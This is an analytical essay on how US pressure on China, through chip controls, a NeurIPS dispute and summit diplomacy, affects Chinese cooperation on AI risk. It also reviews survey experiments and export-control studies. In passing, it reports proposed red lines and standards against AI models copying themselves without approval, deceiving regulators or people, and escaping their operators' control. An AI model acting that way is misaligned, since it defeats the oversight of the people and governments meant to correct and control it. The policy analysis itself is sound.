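By then the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, had decided to retaliate. Its *Statement* (2026) ended funding for scholars who wanted to attend that year's NeurIPS conference and redirected the money to conferences in China, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. The association also said it would not recognise papers that NeurIPS accepted. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. After the organisers apologised, the association still refused to recognise the papers.

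A Chinese scientist who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. A private foundation trying to comply with US sanctions law had published a wider exclusion than it intended. This angered a Chinese scientific body, whose response made submitting a paper look like a career risk.

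Advocates of self-reliance in science gained from the dispute. Chinese scientific bodies approached the organisers of domestic AI conferences to discuss how they could compete better. The accounts do not mention the police or the intelligence services. China could also sustain a boycott more easily than a few years earlier, because in 2025 it had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS. The dispute affected all of machine learning, including any safety research Chinese scientists would have presented there.

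Over a longer period, the share of papers with both Chinese and American authors has fallen. Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. That was three years before the country-wide chip controls and six before the academy's listing, so neither could have started the decline. American scientists partly blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The pandemic probably contributed too.

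Some of the caution comes from the American side. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, says that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. When one of them declines an invitation to Beijing, joint work shrinks without anyone in the Chinese government gaining or losing influence. The co-authorship figures are therefore good evidence that hostility between the two countries reduces cooperation, but not that power has shifted in Beijing. They also cover AI research in general, and the trend for safety papers may be different.

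### What the scientists gained while controls tightened

The scientists' own dialogue series, IDAIS, of which Yao is a main convener, first met in England in October 2023, the month in which Washington extended its chip controls. The participants called for coordinated global action on AI risk. At a later meeting in Beijing, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. IDAIS had held three meetings by October 2024, and each produced a joint statement. Chinese scientists could evidently meet Westerners and sign warnings about AI during two years of tightening controls, though the statements do not bind any government.

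In July 2025, four months after the academy's listing, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for how developers should monitor and respond to the risks of advanced models. They also used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese evaluators had previously done little on dangers such as strategic deception or help with biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with software from the British safety institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, noticed that the laboratory's methods and the risks it studied had moved closer to British and American practice.

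This indirect technical cooperation is hard to stop with export controls because anyone can download the software, and it needs no permission from a foreign partner. But the Shanghai laboratory cannot make any company follow its framework, so the publication is better evidence of growing expertise than of growing power.

An early technical document for China's security standard on generative AI mentioned the severe risks of models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 draft of the national standard left these risks out. The final version of April 2025 did not restore them, according to AI Safety in China, and instead lists 31 risks such as discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have to treat it as binding in practice.

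The scientists' concerns got more attention in a voluntary framework that TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published in September 2024. It covered the risks that people could lose control of AI or use it to help make biological and chemical weapons. Technical standards now build on its successor, Framework 2.0. If they require companies to test for loss of control, that will matter more than joint statements.

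It is hard to say how much of this the scientists achieved. Singer and colleagues think the people around CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's call for risk warning and emergency response at the April 2025 Politburo session, but the official summary does not attribute it to anyone. Models also became more capable over these years, which would have made officials more worried whoever advised them. The CAC, which the scientists do not run, gained the most authority over severe risks.

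The scientists might have achieved more without American pressure, but these gains are evidence against the stronger claim that US hostility drives advocates of cooperation out of Chinese policymaking.

### Whether Beijing only wants standing abroad

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that Beijing supports Yao, Xue and Fu because they win China a place in international discussions, and ignores them at home. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global affairs.

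CnAISDA's design fits this view well. In 2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. When Fu Ying presented the association in a Hong Kong newspaper, she also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who has warned about their dangers. Many of the leading open-source models are Chinese, so her argument served China's companies as well as its reputation.

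Other evidence fits it less well. Yao gave his warning about elimination at the 2024 Shanghai conference, which was still an almost entirely domestic event, so he did not write it for foreigners. In December of that year 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance under MIIT had drawn up. These closely resemble the Seoul commitments, but a foreign audience did not need a second, Chinese set. The Chinese commitments may not mean much in practice. DeepSeek did not join when the companies renewed them in July 2025, and AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul version had fulfilled it.

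CnAISDA was still active a year and a half after Washington turned against the language of safety in early 2025, which suggests that Beijing wanted more from it than American approval. A sceptic can still explain its survival as diplomacy, because British, Singaporean and other foreign visitors kept coming to its events and the American retreat gave China a chance to look like the more responsible power. A budget for testing Chinese models would be much harder to explain that way, but CnAISDA is not known to have one.

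If the sceptic is right, the scientists are more exposed to American decisions, because their value to Beijing depends on whether foreigners will meet them. An American invitation strengthens them, and a blacklisting gives Beijing less reason to support them. But Beijing can also seek standing by sending them to London, Singapore and the United Nations, and American hostility may make those trips more useful. Chinese scientists could then keep their influence and their foreign contacts while working less and less with the United States, which builds most of the frontier models outside China.

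## The record of US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The record since 2023 mostly contradicts the prediction that Beijing will be less willing to talk after new US restrictions and more willing after Washington relaxes them, which is what we would expect if US hostility weakens cooperation on AI risk. China joined several rounds of talks within weeks of new restrictions, and in November 2026 Xi appealed for cooperation three days after a new restriction. But neither government has accepted much of a limit on its AI, so the record is better evidence of Beijing's willingness to meet than of its willingness to accept limits.

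### From Bletchley to Lima

Washington widened its chip controls on 17 October 2023. The next day Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China called for international cooperation on AI and objected to countries disrupting AI supply chains. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, went to the British summit at Bletchley Park, where China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

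On 15 November Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risk. They also restored high-level military contacts, which Beijing had broken off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

The AI talks took six months to arrange and were held only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A week earlier, Washington had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods on the day of the meeting. The Chinese delegation still attended, and complained about US restrictions on Chinese AI, while the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. A senior director of the National Security Council and the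 State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led for the United States.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been asking China for this pledge, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. Less than three weeks before the meeting, the US Treasury had completed its rules restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. Sixteen days after the meeting, the United States added another 140 entities to the Entity List. A Chinese official who had argued for the pledge therefore could not point to any American restraint in return, though nobody had promised any.

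The Geneva channel ended when Trump took office in January 2025, and the two governments held no formal AI talks for about twenty months. Asia Society blames the channel's staffing, because both sides had relied on generalist diplomats and White House aides instead of institutions with technical skill and authority over advanced models. The new administration had also turned against the language of AI safety. When Xi met Trump in Busan in October 2025, he named AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, so the gap is not good evidence that Beijing had lost interest.

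### A dialogue inside the trade talks

The Beijing summit of May 2026 fits the prediction best. It came after Washington had spent several months relaxing its chip controls, and Beijing announced a new government dialogue on AI as one of the formal results. Asia Society notes that Washington at first issued no matching statement.

The relaxation did not last. At the end of May, the Commerce Department confirmed that its chip controls covered Chinese firms abroad. In June, Washington briefly barred foreign citizens from using two of the most advanced models made by Anthropic, an American developer, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. In July, He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads the trade talks, complained to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about new US trade curbs.

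He nevertheless discussed AI with Bessent in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks that also included the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, Caixin reported. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The MFA had already described Geneva as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so each ministry was counting from the first talks in its own channel.

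The next day, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI incidents (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Trump and Xi confirmed this at their Washington summit later that week, and each government published its own text, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts mention a channel for incidents, but neither defines an incident or specifies who will answer a call.

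Yuyuan Tantian, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, described what Beijing might want from the next session. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggested that the governments could do three things: agree on which risks count as severe; settle which incidents each must report, how fast, and what happens if one of them fails to; and give China and other countries a larger part in governing AI.

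Bessent's list overlapped with the first two. He mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he added that the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

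### Shenzhen and the November session

On 16 November Washington issued its rule on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Xi said China and the United States should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said the same day that his government opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation, but its account described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

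On 20 November Bessent announced a more definite outcome. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first standard would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large operation. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

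The September agreement is firmer than the May dialogue or the November understanding because both governments published it. Washington did not at first confirm the dialogue that Beijing announced in May, and Beijing did not put in writing the understanding that Washington announced in November.

It is unconfirmed whether the November session of the new dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It said officials were preparing the session within the trade mechanism and had discussed the agenda and participants several times, in person and online. No attendance list or result is publicly known, but the session may still have taken place, since a working meeting can easily go unreported for a few days.

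The American side might also count the Shenzhen talks as the promised exchange. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, and the White House had promised only an exchange "by" November. Chinese media seem to have expected a separate meeting. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen talks, Caixin still described the next dialogue in a caption as due that month.

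The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of the tariff truce.

### Whether pressure made Beijing less willing

| Talks | US measures shortly before | Who led for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Tighter: wider chip controls | Vice minister of science | Joint declaration on AI risk |
| Woodside, November 2023 | Tighter: the same controls | Xi | Agreement to hold AI talks |
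| Geneva, May 2024 | Tighter: Huawei licences revoked, new tariffs | MFA | Exchange of views, no second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tighter: investment rules | Xi | Pledge on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Looser: H200 sales, case-by-case review | Xi | Dialogue, at first announced only by Beijing |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Mixed: controls on Chinese firms abroad, but a trade truce | He Lifeng, then Xi | Dialogue and incident channel |
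| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tighter: rule on overseas data centres | Xi | Spoken understanding on military AI |

Five of the seven episodes followed new US restrictions, and only one clearly followed a relaxation. On a simple reading, US pressure does not make Beijing less willing to talk about AI, and may make it more willing.

The second conclusion is too strong. Governments arrange summits months in advance, and Washington often toughens its position just before one, so restrictions and talks tend to fall close together even if neither causes the other. Cancelling a summit over a chip rule would also hurt Xi much more than the rule does, so his decision not to cancel is weak evidence that the rule didn't trouble him. The unconfirmed session of 27 November is a better test than Shenzhen because working-level meetings are easier to cancel and this was the first one due after the new rule.

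Beijing has cancelled talks to punish Washington over Taiwan. It cut military contacts after Pelosi's visit in 2022, and in July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks over US weapons sales to the island. It is not known to have cancelled a government meeting on AI over export controls. Hostility over Taiwan may therefore harm cooperation more than hostility over chips, although most of the argument about AI concerns chip controls.

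The table also omits talks that might have happened under other circumstances. Nobody outside the two governments can rule out that Beijing would have agreed to a second round in Geneva if Washington had not raised tariffs on the day of the first. But a second round also needed Washington's agreement, and in 2025 Washington was less interested in a dialogue than Beijing was.

### Other reasons for the talks of 2026

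Relations between the leaders changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that two presidents have never met so often in a single year. A Chinese official who knows that Xi will see Trump four times has a strong reason to find something for them to announce, and an AI dialogue is easier to offer than a concession on tariffs or Taiwan.

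The trade truce gave both sides another reason to keep talking, since neither would have wanted to lose it over a quarrel about AI. By November they were discussing lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China had promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans. The two countries' armed forces also held their annual talks on safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, just after the new chip rule, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). If the general state of relations kept the military talks going, it may also explain the AI talks, without any change in how Beijing thinks about AI.

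The technology had also become more alarming. Models could do far more in 2026 than in 2023, and by September OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which its systems behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. In 2023, an official who wanted a hotline for such incidents had to use a hypothetical example. Both sides' plans for the dialogue reflect this change. Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that escape from their operators, and Bessent about agents that cannot be controlled.

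Each of these explanations predicts more cooperation in 2026, so that year's talks can't show how much each contributed. This makes it risky to credit the relaxation of chip controls. If US pressure was still reducing cooperation during 2026, the summits and the incidents could have hidden that effect by increasing cooperation even more.

The Biden years are a somewhat cleaner test, because the two leaders met rarely and there was no trade truce. China still joined the Bletchley summit, sent a delegation to Geneva and made the nuclear pledge in Lima while the US was tightening chip controls. In 2024 the two countries also co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI. This is fairly good evidence that chip controls don't stop Beijing from talking, though ChatGPT and Britain's invitation had also given it new reasons to talk.

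### Who speaks for China

The foreign ministry led for China at the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the lead passed to a more senior official, He Lifeng. As a Politburo member, he far outranks the head of a foreign ministry department.

The diplomats lost a role they had once held, as the third part of the claim predicts, but they lost it during a truce, when the claim predicts they would recover. Washington's choice of negotiator is a simpler explanation. In 2024 the White House and the State Department ran the American side, and they met Chinese diplomats. By 2026 Trump had put Bessent in charge of trade talks with China. The AI dialogue grew out of those talks, in which He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart. The United States can apparently change who speaks for China on AI without putting any pressure on China.

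The foreign ministry remains active on AI. On 28 September, four days after MOFCOM described the talks as part of the trade mechanism, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", the ministry's name for the Geneva channel. He also called for the United Nations, where his ministry represents China, to play the central role in governing AI. Guo may simply have been using the official name, but the two ministries could also be competing over who runs the dialogue.

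No official of the MSS, the MPS or the Central National Security Commission has publicly led any of the talks. If security officials had taken over AI policy, we might expect them to control dealings with the Americans too, so this is evidence against the second part of the claim. The evidence is weak because these bodies seldom meet foreigners, however much power they have at home. The MSS, for example, could decide what He may disclose about Chinese models without sending anyone to New York.

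The incident channel may reveal more, since someone in Beijing will have to decide whether to tell Washington that a Chinese model has escaped control. If the CAC's technical bodies, which already work on loss of control, get that job, the security apparatus will have gained a role through cooperation with the United States. If the MSS gets it, Beijing may rarely use the channel. An economic official would probably have less reason than either to keep an accident secret, but would know less about what had happened.

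Putting AI in the trade channel places it under He Lifeng, who has the rank to get an agreement approved, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. But his main business is tariffs and investment, and a dispute over either could hold up a discussion of model testing. He also used to run the NDRC, so its planners already have a connection to him, while the scientists who worry about AI risk have to be invited to the talks. Asia Society suggests watching for whether one of those scientists, Zeng Yi, joins the Chinese team. His inclusion would be evidence that Beijing wants technical results and that the scientists have gained some influence. Until the delegates' names are public, the talks show that Chinese leaders support cooperation, but not that its best-known advocates have any say in it.

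### Talking and accepting limits

Most of what China has agreed to since 2023 does little to constrain it. The Bletchley declaration is not binding. In the Lima pledge, Beijing gave up nothing it is known to have planned, and the pledge has no means of verification. An incident channel does not require either side to slow down, and it does not clearly require either to call until the governments define an incident.

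Yuyuan Tantian's second proposal is more demanding because it includes deadlines for reporting and consequences for a government that fails to report. A government that accepted it would have to tell a rival about its accidents, which might reveal what its best models can do. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, would extend the talks to what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would constrain Chinese companies directly, and the planners and industrial ministries would have something to lose.

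Beijing has not had to choose, because Washington has offered it no such agreement. Bessent made no commitment on 10 November to limit the technology, World Journal reports, and he said after Shenzhen that the United States must stay ahead. Trump talked of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" after the same meeting but gave no details, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report and a fairly weak source. Xi gives up nothing by calling for shared rules as long as he expects Trump to reject them. He also gains by looking like the more responsible leader. His appeal in Shenzhen is therefore equally consistent with a real wish for limits on AI and with a wish for good publicity.

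The understanding on military AI could become a better test, because part of the security apparatus has a reason to resist it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an enemy. Keeping a human involved in every decision would slow them down. A written commitment that defined which decisions it covered would suggest that Xi was willing to overrule his officers on a matter they care about. He has not made one so far, and the United States has not published one either.

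## Experiments and statistical studies

Every chip decision and diplomatic meeting since 2022 had several possible causes, and nobody can rerun events without the American pressure. Experiments can compare people who differ only in what researchers told them, and statistical studies can compare companies that a US rule affected with similar companies that it didn't. Both methods separate causes better than case studies do. But researchers have mostly used them to study what Chinese citizens think and what Chinese companies do, while the claim about US hostility concerns which agencies and officials gain influence.

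### Chinese citizens and US economic pressure

In a survey experiment, researchers give some randomly chosen respondents a piece of information and then ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups answer differently, the information is probably the reason. In *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism* (2022), Steinberg and Tan report three such experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. US protectionism made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced the same result.

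Some of this was a wish to retaliate against the United States, but respondents also became less keen on trade with the rest of the world. Steinberg and Tan call this generalised reciprocity. If officials reacted the same way, US hostility would also damage China's cooperation with Britain or Singapore, yet Chinese AI scientists have kept meeting people from both. A citizen could also turn against sharing technology and still want countries to prevent accidents together. Even so, the study is the closest experimental support for the idea that US pressure makes cooperation harder to defend in China.

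Economic coercion can also reduce support for the change it demands. *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion* (Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg, 2020) reached this conclusion by studying American pressure on China over its currency. It considered several ways a threat could change people's minds, including their material interests and their national identity. If Washington threatened new chip controls unless China adopted a particular safety rule, Chinese scientists who already wanted the rule might find it harder to argue for.

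Pressure can also make people want a settlement. In *Harnessing the Masses*, Yue (2021) surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in two waves as the trade war escalated, in August 2018 and January 2019. Yue randomly assigned them different hypothetical outcomes of the dispute and asked whether they approved of the government. Respondents liked standing firm for improving China's reputation for resolve but disliked the economic losses from US tariffs. In August, the losses mattered less than a fifth as much as reputation. By January, they mattered about half as much, and the two mattered almost equally to respondents with a warmer view of the United States.

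The trade war therefore seems to have helped the hard line at first and then weakened it as the costs rose. Chip controls may not follow the same course, because their costs fall on a small number of technology companies and most citizens would hardly notice them.

Yue also compared political attitudes before and after the trade war began, and did the same for China's 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands. Anti-foreign feeling rose moderately, but general support for the political system did not change. American hostility apparently does not reliably make the leadership more popular.

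### Provocation and backing down

Chinese leaders take a risk when they tell the public that a foreign country has provoked them. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined two survey experiments with a quasi-experiment that used a real event, US naval patrols in the South China Sea, in place of random assignment. Citizens who saw an incident as provocative disapproved more when the government failed to respond with tough action, rather than simply rallying behind it.

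A government can apparently avoid some of this disapproval by making vague threats. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats even when no action followed. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, threatened countermeasures against the US data-centre rule of November 2026 and a week later extended a concession on minerals. If people judge chip disputes as they judge territorial disputes, the ministry probably lost little domestic approval by doing this.

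The reason for a concession also affects how popular it is. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) used a 2015 survey experiment to compare ways a Chinese leader could back down in an imaginary conflict with Japan. Approval was higher than for a plain concession when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the harm war would do to development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It was lower when he backed down because of US military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

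This is a reason to doubt that pressure can force Beijing into an agreement on AI. A Chinese official could defend limits on AI as good for China's own development, but would have more trouble defending the same limits as a concession made in exchange for chips. However, the threat in the experiment was military, and losing access to Nvidia's chips is much less humiliating than retreating from the US Navy.

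American boasting may also make it harder for Beijing to compromise. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo, 2024), an experiment conducted during the trade war, tested ways for Beijing to present a compromise as a victory. Some of them reduced public disapproval of easing the conflict. But Washington could undermine this effect by claiming victory too, even if it was the side that had backed down. Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology was a boast of this kind, but the reported anger over it was among senior leaders, and the experiment measured public opinion.

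*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) repeated a range of survey experiments to test whether using a hypothetical scenario changes the results. It made no substantive difference, but adding more context weakened the effects. A real dispute over chips comes with a great deal of context, so its effect on opinion is probably smaller than experiments with imaginary crises suggest.

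### Suspicion and perspective-taking

Organisers of dialogues between Chinese and American experts often hope that each side will learn how it looks to the other. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this hope with parallel survey experiments in both countries. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both publics, and it was especially strong among Chinese respondents. People who think this way see their own country's moves as defensive and don't realise how threatening those moves look from outside.

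Getting people to take the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences, often towards escalation. This is plausible, because a Chinese respondent who seriously imagines how Washington sees China's rise may conclude that the Americans really intend to stop it.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, tested other ways to reduce the sense of threat, using surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each country's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts seemed to help much. Advocates of cooperation on AI risk therefore can't count on explanation alone to calm a suspicious public. Comparing the two waves would reveal little about the effect of the first country-wide chip controls, which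 came between them, because so much else happened between 2020 and 2023.

### From citizens to officials

The Chinese samples in these experiments came from the general public, so none measures how US pressure affects Chinese AI researchers, policy experts or officials. Specialists disagree about how much ordinary citizens influence Chinese foreign policy. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes one view in which popular nationalism drives decisions and another in which the Propaganda Department manages opinion to suit those decisions. *Managing Nationalism* (Chan and Quek, 2024) gives some support to the second view. In its national survey experiments, arguments the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though their feelings did not always change. The arguments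 were less effective with very patriotic people.

If Beijing can do this, public anger over chip controls need not stop it from cooperating with Americans on AI. The public also pays much less attention to export licences than to island disputes. US pressure therefore probably affects Chinese AI policy only in a minor way through public opinion.

The experiments would still be useful if officials reacted as citizens do. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people, and found smaller gaps in decision-making than other political scientists expected. Many differences in attitude came from the make-up of the two groups rather than from expertise. It is uncertain whether these findings extend to Chinese ministries, where officials' views of the United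 States can affect their careers.

Surveys of Chinese elites suggest that they are no less hawkish than the public. Jessica Chen Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, especially among internet users and elites. Swaine, Odell and colleagues (2013) worked with a Chinese partner organisation to survey elites and the public in the US and China, and found little strategic trust. That was five years before the trade war, so the later chip controls cannot explain the low trust.

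Officials also decide in groups. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. If Chinese committees work this way, a group that concluded in October 2022 that Washington meant to hold China back would be slow to revise that view when Trump offered the H200. That would fit Beijing's long refusal to let the chip in.

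A study of finance provides better evidence about elites, although it is not an experiment. *The logic of partial RMB internationalization* examines public commentary by Chinese elites on the threat of US financial sanctions. Since 2018, these elites have concentrated on preparing for a possible "financial war". They came to see wider foreign use of China's currency as more urgent, but they also decided that letting capital flow freely across the border was too dangerous. Their compromise is for China to keep strict control of capital and encourage trading partners to join its payment systems.

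In that case, fear of the United States strengthened the arguments for self-reliance and state control, at the expense of people who wanted a more open financial system. The claim predicts roughly the same for AI. But public commentary may differ from what officials say in private, and a better argument does not always bring an agency more power.

### Companies hit by the 2007 China Rule

The most careful estimate of how US export controls affect Chinese companies concerns a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in June 2007. It required exporters to get a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military applications if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were meant for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, a working paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), compares Chinese firms that the rule affected with firms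 it narrowly missed.

The Bureau's draft had covered 77 categories of goods. After a review it dropped 18 of them because of their limited military use, the small scale of US exports, or the ease of buying them elsewhere. Liu and colleagues treat a firm as affected if it had imported any of the 59 remaining categories before 2007. Their comparison group consists of firms that had imported the dropped goods but none of the controlled ones. The method is called difference-in-differences:

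effect of the rule = (change among affected firms) − (change among comparison firms)

Anything that influenced both groups equally, such as China's rapid growth, cancels out. Liu and colleagues also adjust for permanent differences between firms, for events in each county in each year, and for how fast and how innovative each firm was before the rule.

The rule worked as an embargo. The value of affected firms' purchases of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The firms then did more research of their own, as the first column of estimates shows. The other two columns report whether each result holds with different comparison firms. The matched test pairs each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one. The synthetic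 test weights the comparison firms so that their earlier path resembles that of the affected firms, but it needs complete data for every year, so its sample is much smaller.

| Outcome for affected firms | Main estimate | Matched firms | Synthetic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% | Not significant | Significant |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | Significant | Not significant |
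| Patents on controlled technologies | +65.1% | Significant | Significant |
| Patents on other technologies | +41.6% | Significant | Not significant |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Significant | Significant |

The rise in patents on controlled technologies is the most reliable of these results. But affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%.

Patent applications in the restricted technologies by domestic suppliers of the controlled goods also rose, by 361%, but the increase was only 0.07 applications per supplier per year. That implies a starting rate of about 0.02, or one application a year for every fifty suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. The sample could include suppliers that won their customers because of the rule, which would exaggerate the effect.

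Beijing might have promoted research on the controlled goods even without the American rule, because the Bureau kept controls on the goods with the most military value and China's fifteen-year science plan of 2006 had just made dependence on foreign core technology a national concern. But affected and comparison firms had similar trends in research and patenting before 2007, and private companies account for the response. If a state programme had caused it, we would expect state-owned firms to show it most clearly, though the sample contained too few of them to be sure.

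The result somewhat weakens the argument that China's chip drive came before US pressure. By the time Beijing set up the Big Fund in 2014, US controls had apparently been pushing private Chinese companies towards their own technology for several years.

The 2007 estimates are harder to apply to AI chips. The data end in 2013 and count patents, which do not always lead to better products. Advanced chipmaking depends on machines that only one company sells, so Chinese firms can't replace them as quickly as they could many of the goods covered by the 2007 rule. But Chinese companies are far more capable now, and the state spends much more to help them.

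### Open models and the chip controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, suggest that when foreign chips and closed models become less dependable, Chinese developers turn to open models that they can run and modify themselves. They looked for this response on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each project they counted forks, which are copies that other programmers make to use or change the code.

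After these events, forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series representing China and by 0.012 in the one representing the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim to have proved that US policy caused it.

The study's method for identifying Chinese activity is weak. It counts forks (copies of a project) made in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and those made in the last six as American. Every fork made in Europe or India is therefore counted as Chinese or American. If the study uses universal time, as GitHub's public records do, a fork made in New York at 9 a.m. counts as Chinese.

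Interest in the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 could also easily explain some of that increase. DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024, a little over three weeks after the last of the four events, and the study covers five weeks on either side of each event.

Jin and colleagues also report that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more, relative to Americans, on getting by with less computing power. A chip shortage should have this effect, but the study compares numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's output. Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general, which would increase the number of papers on almost any topic.

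If the basic finding is right, it fits the claim about self-reliance better than the claim about the security apparatus, because a security apparatus that was gaining power over AI would have good reason to object to open models. Open models also preserve some contact between the two countries. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, although US patents almost never mention them.

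### Subsidies after sanctions

Private research spending and state subsidies have different political effects. A company that has paid to develop its own substitute for an import wants protection from American competitors, while a subsidy gives an agency a budget and companies that depend on it. Liu and colleagues measured imports, research and patents, so their estimates cover private research spending but not subsidies.

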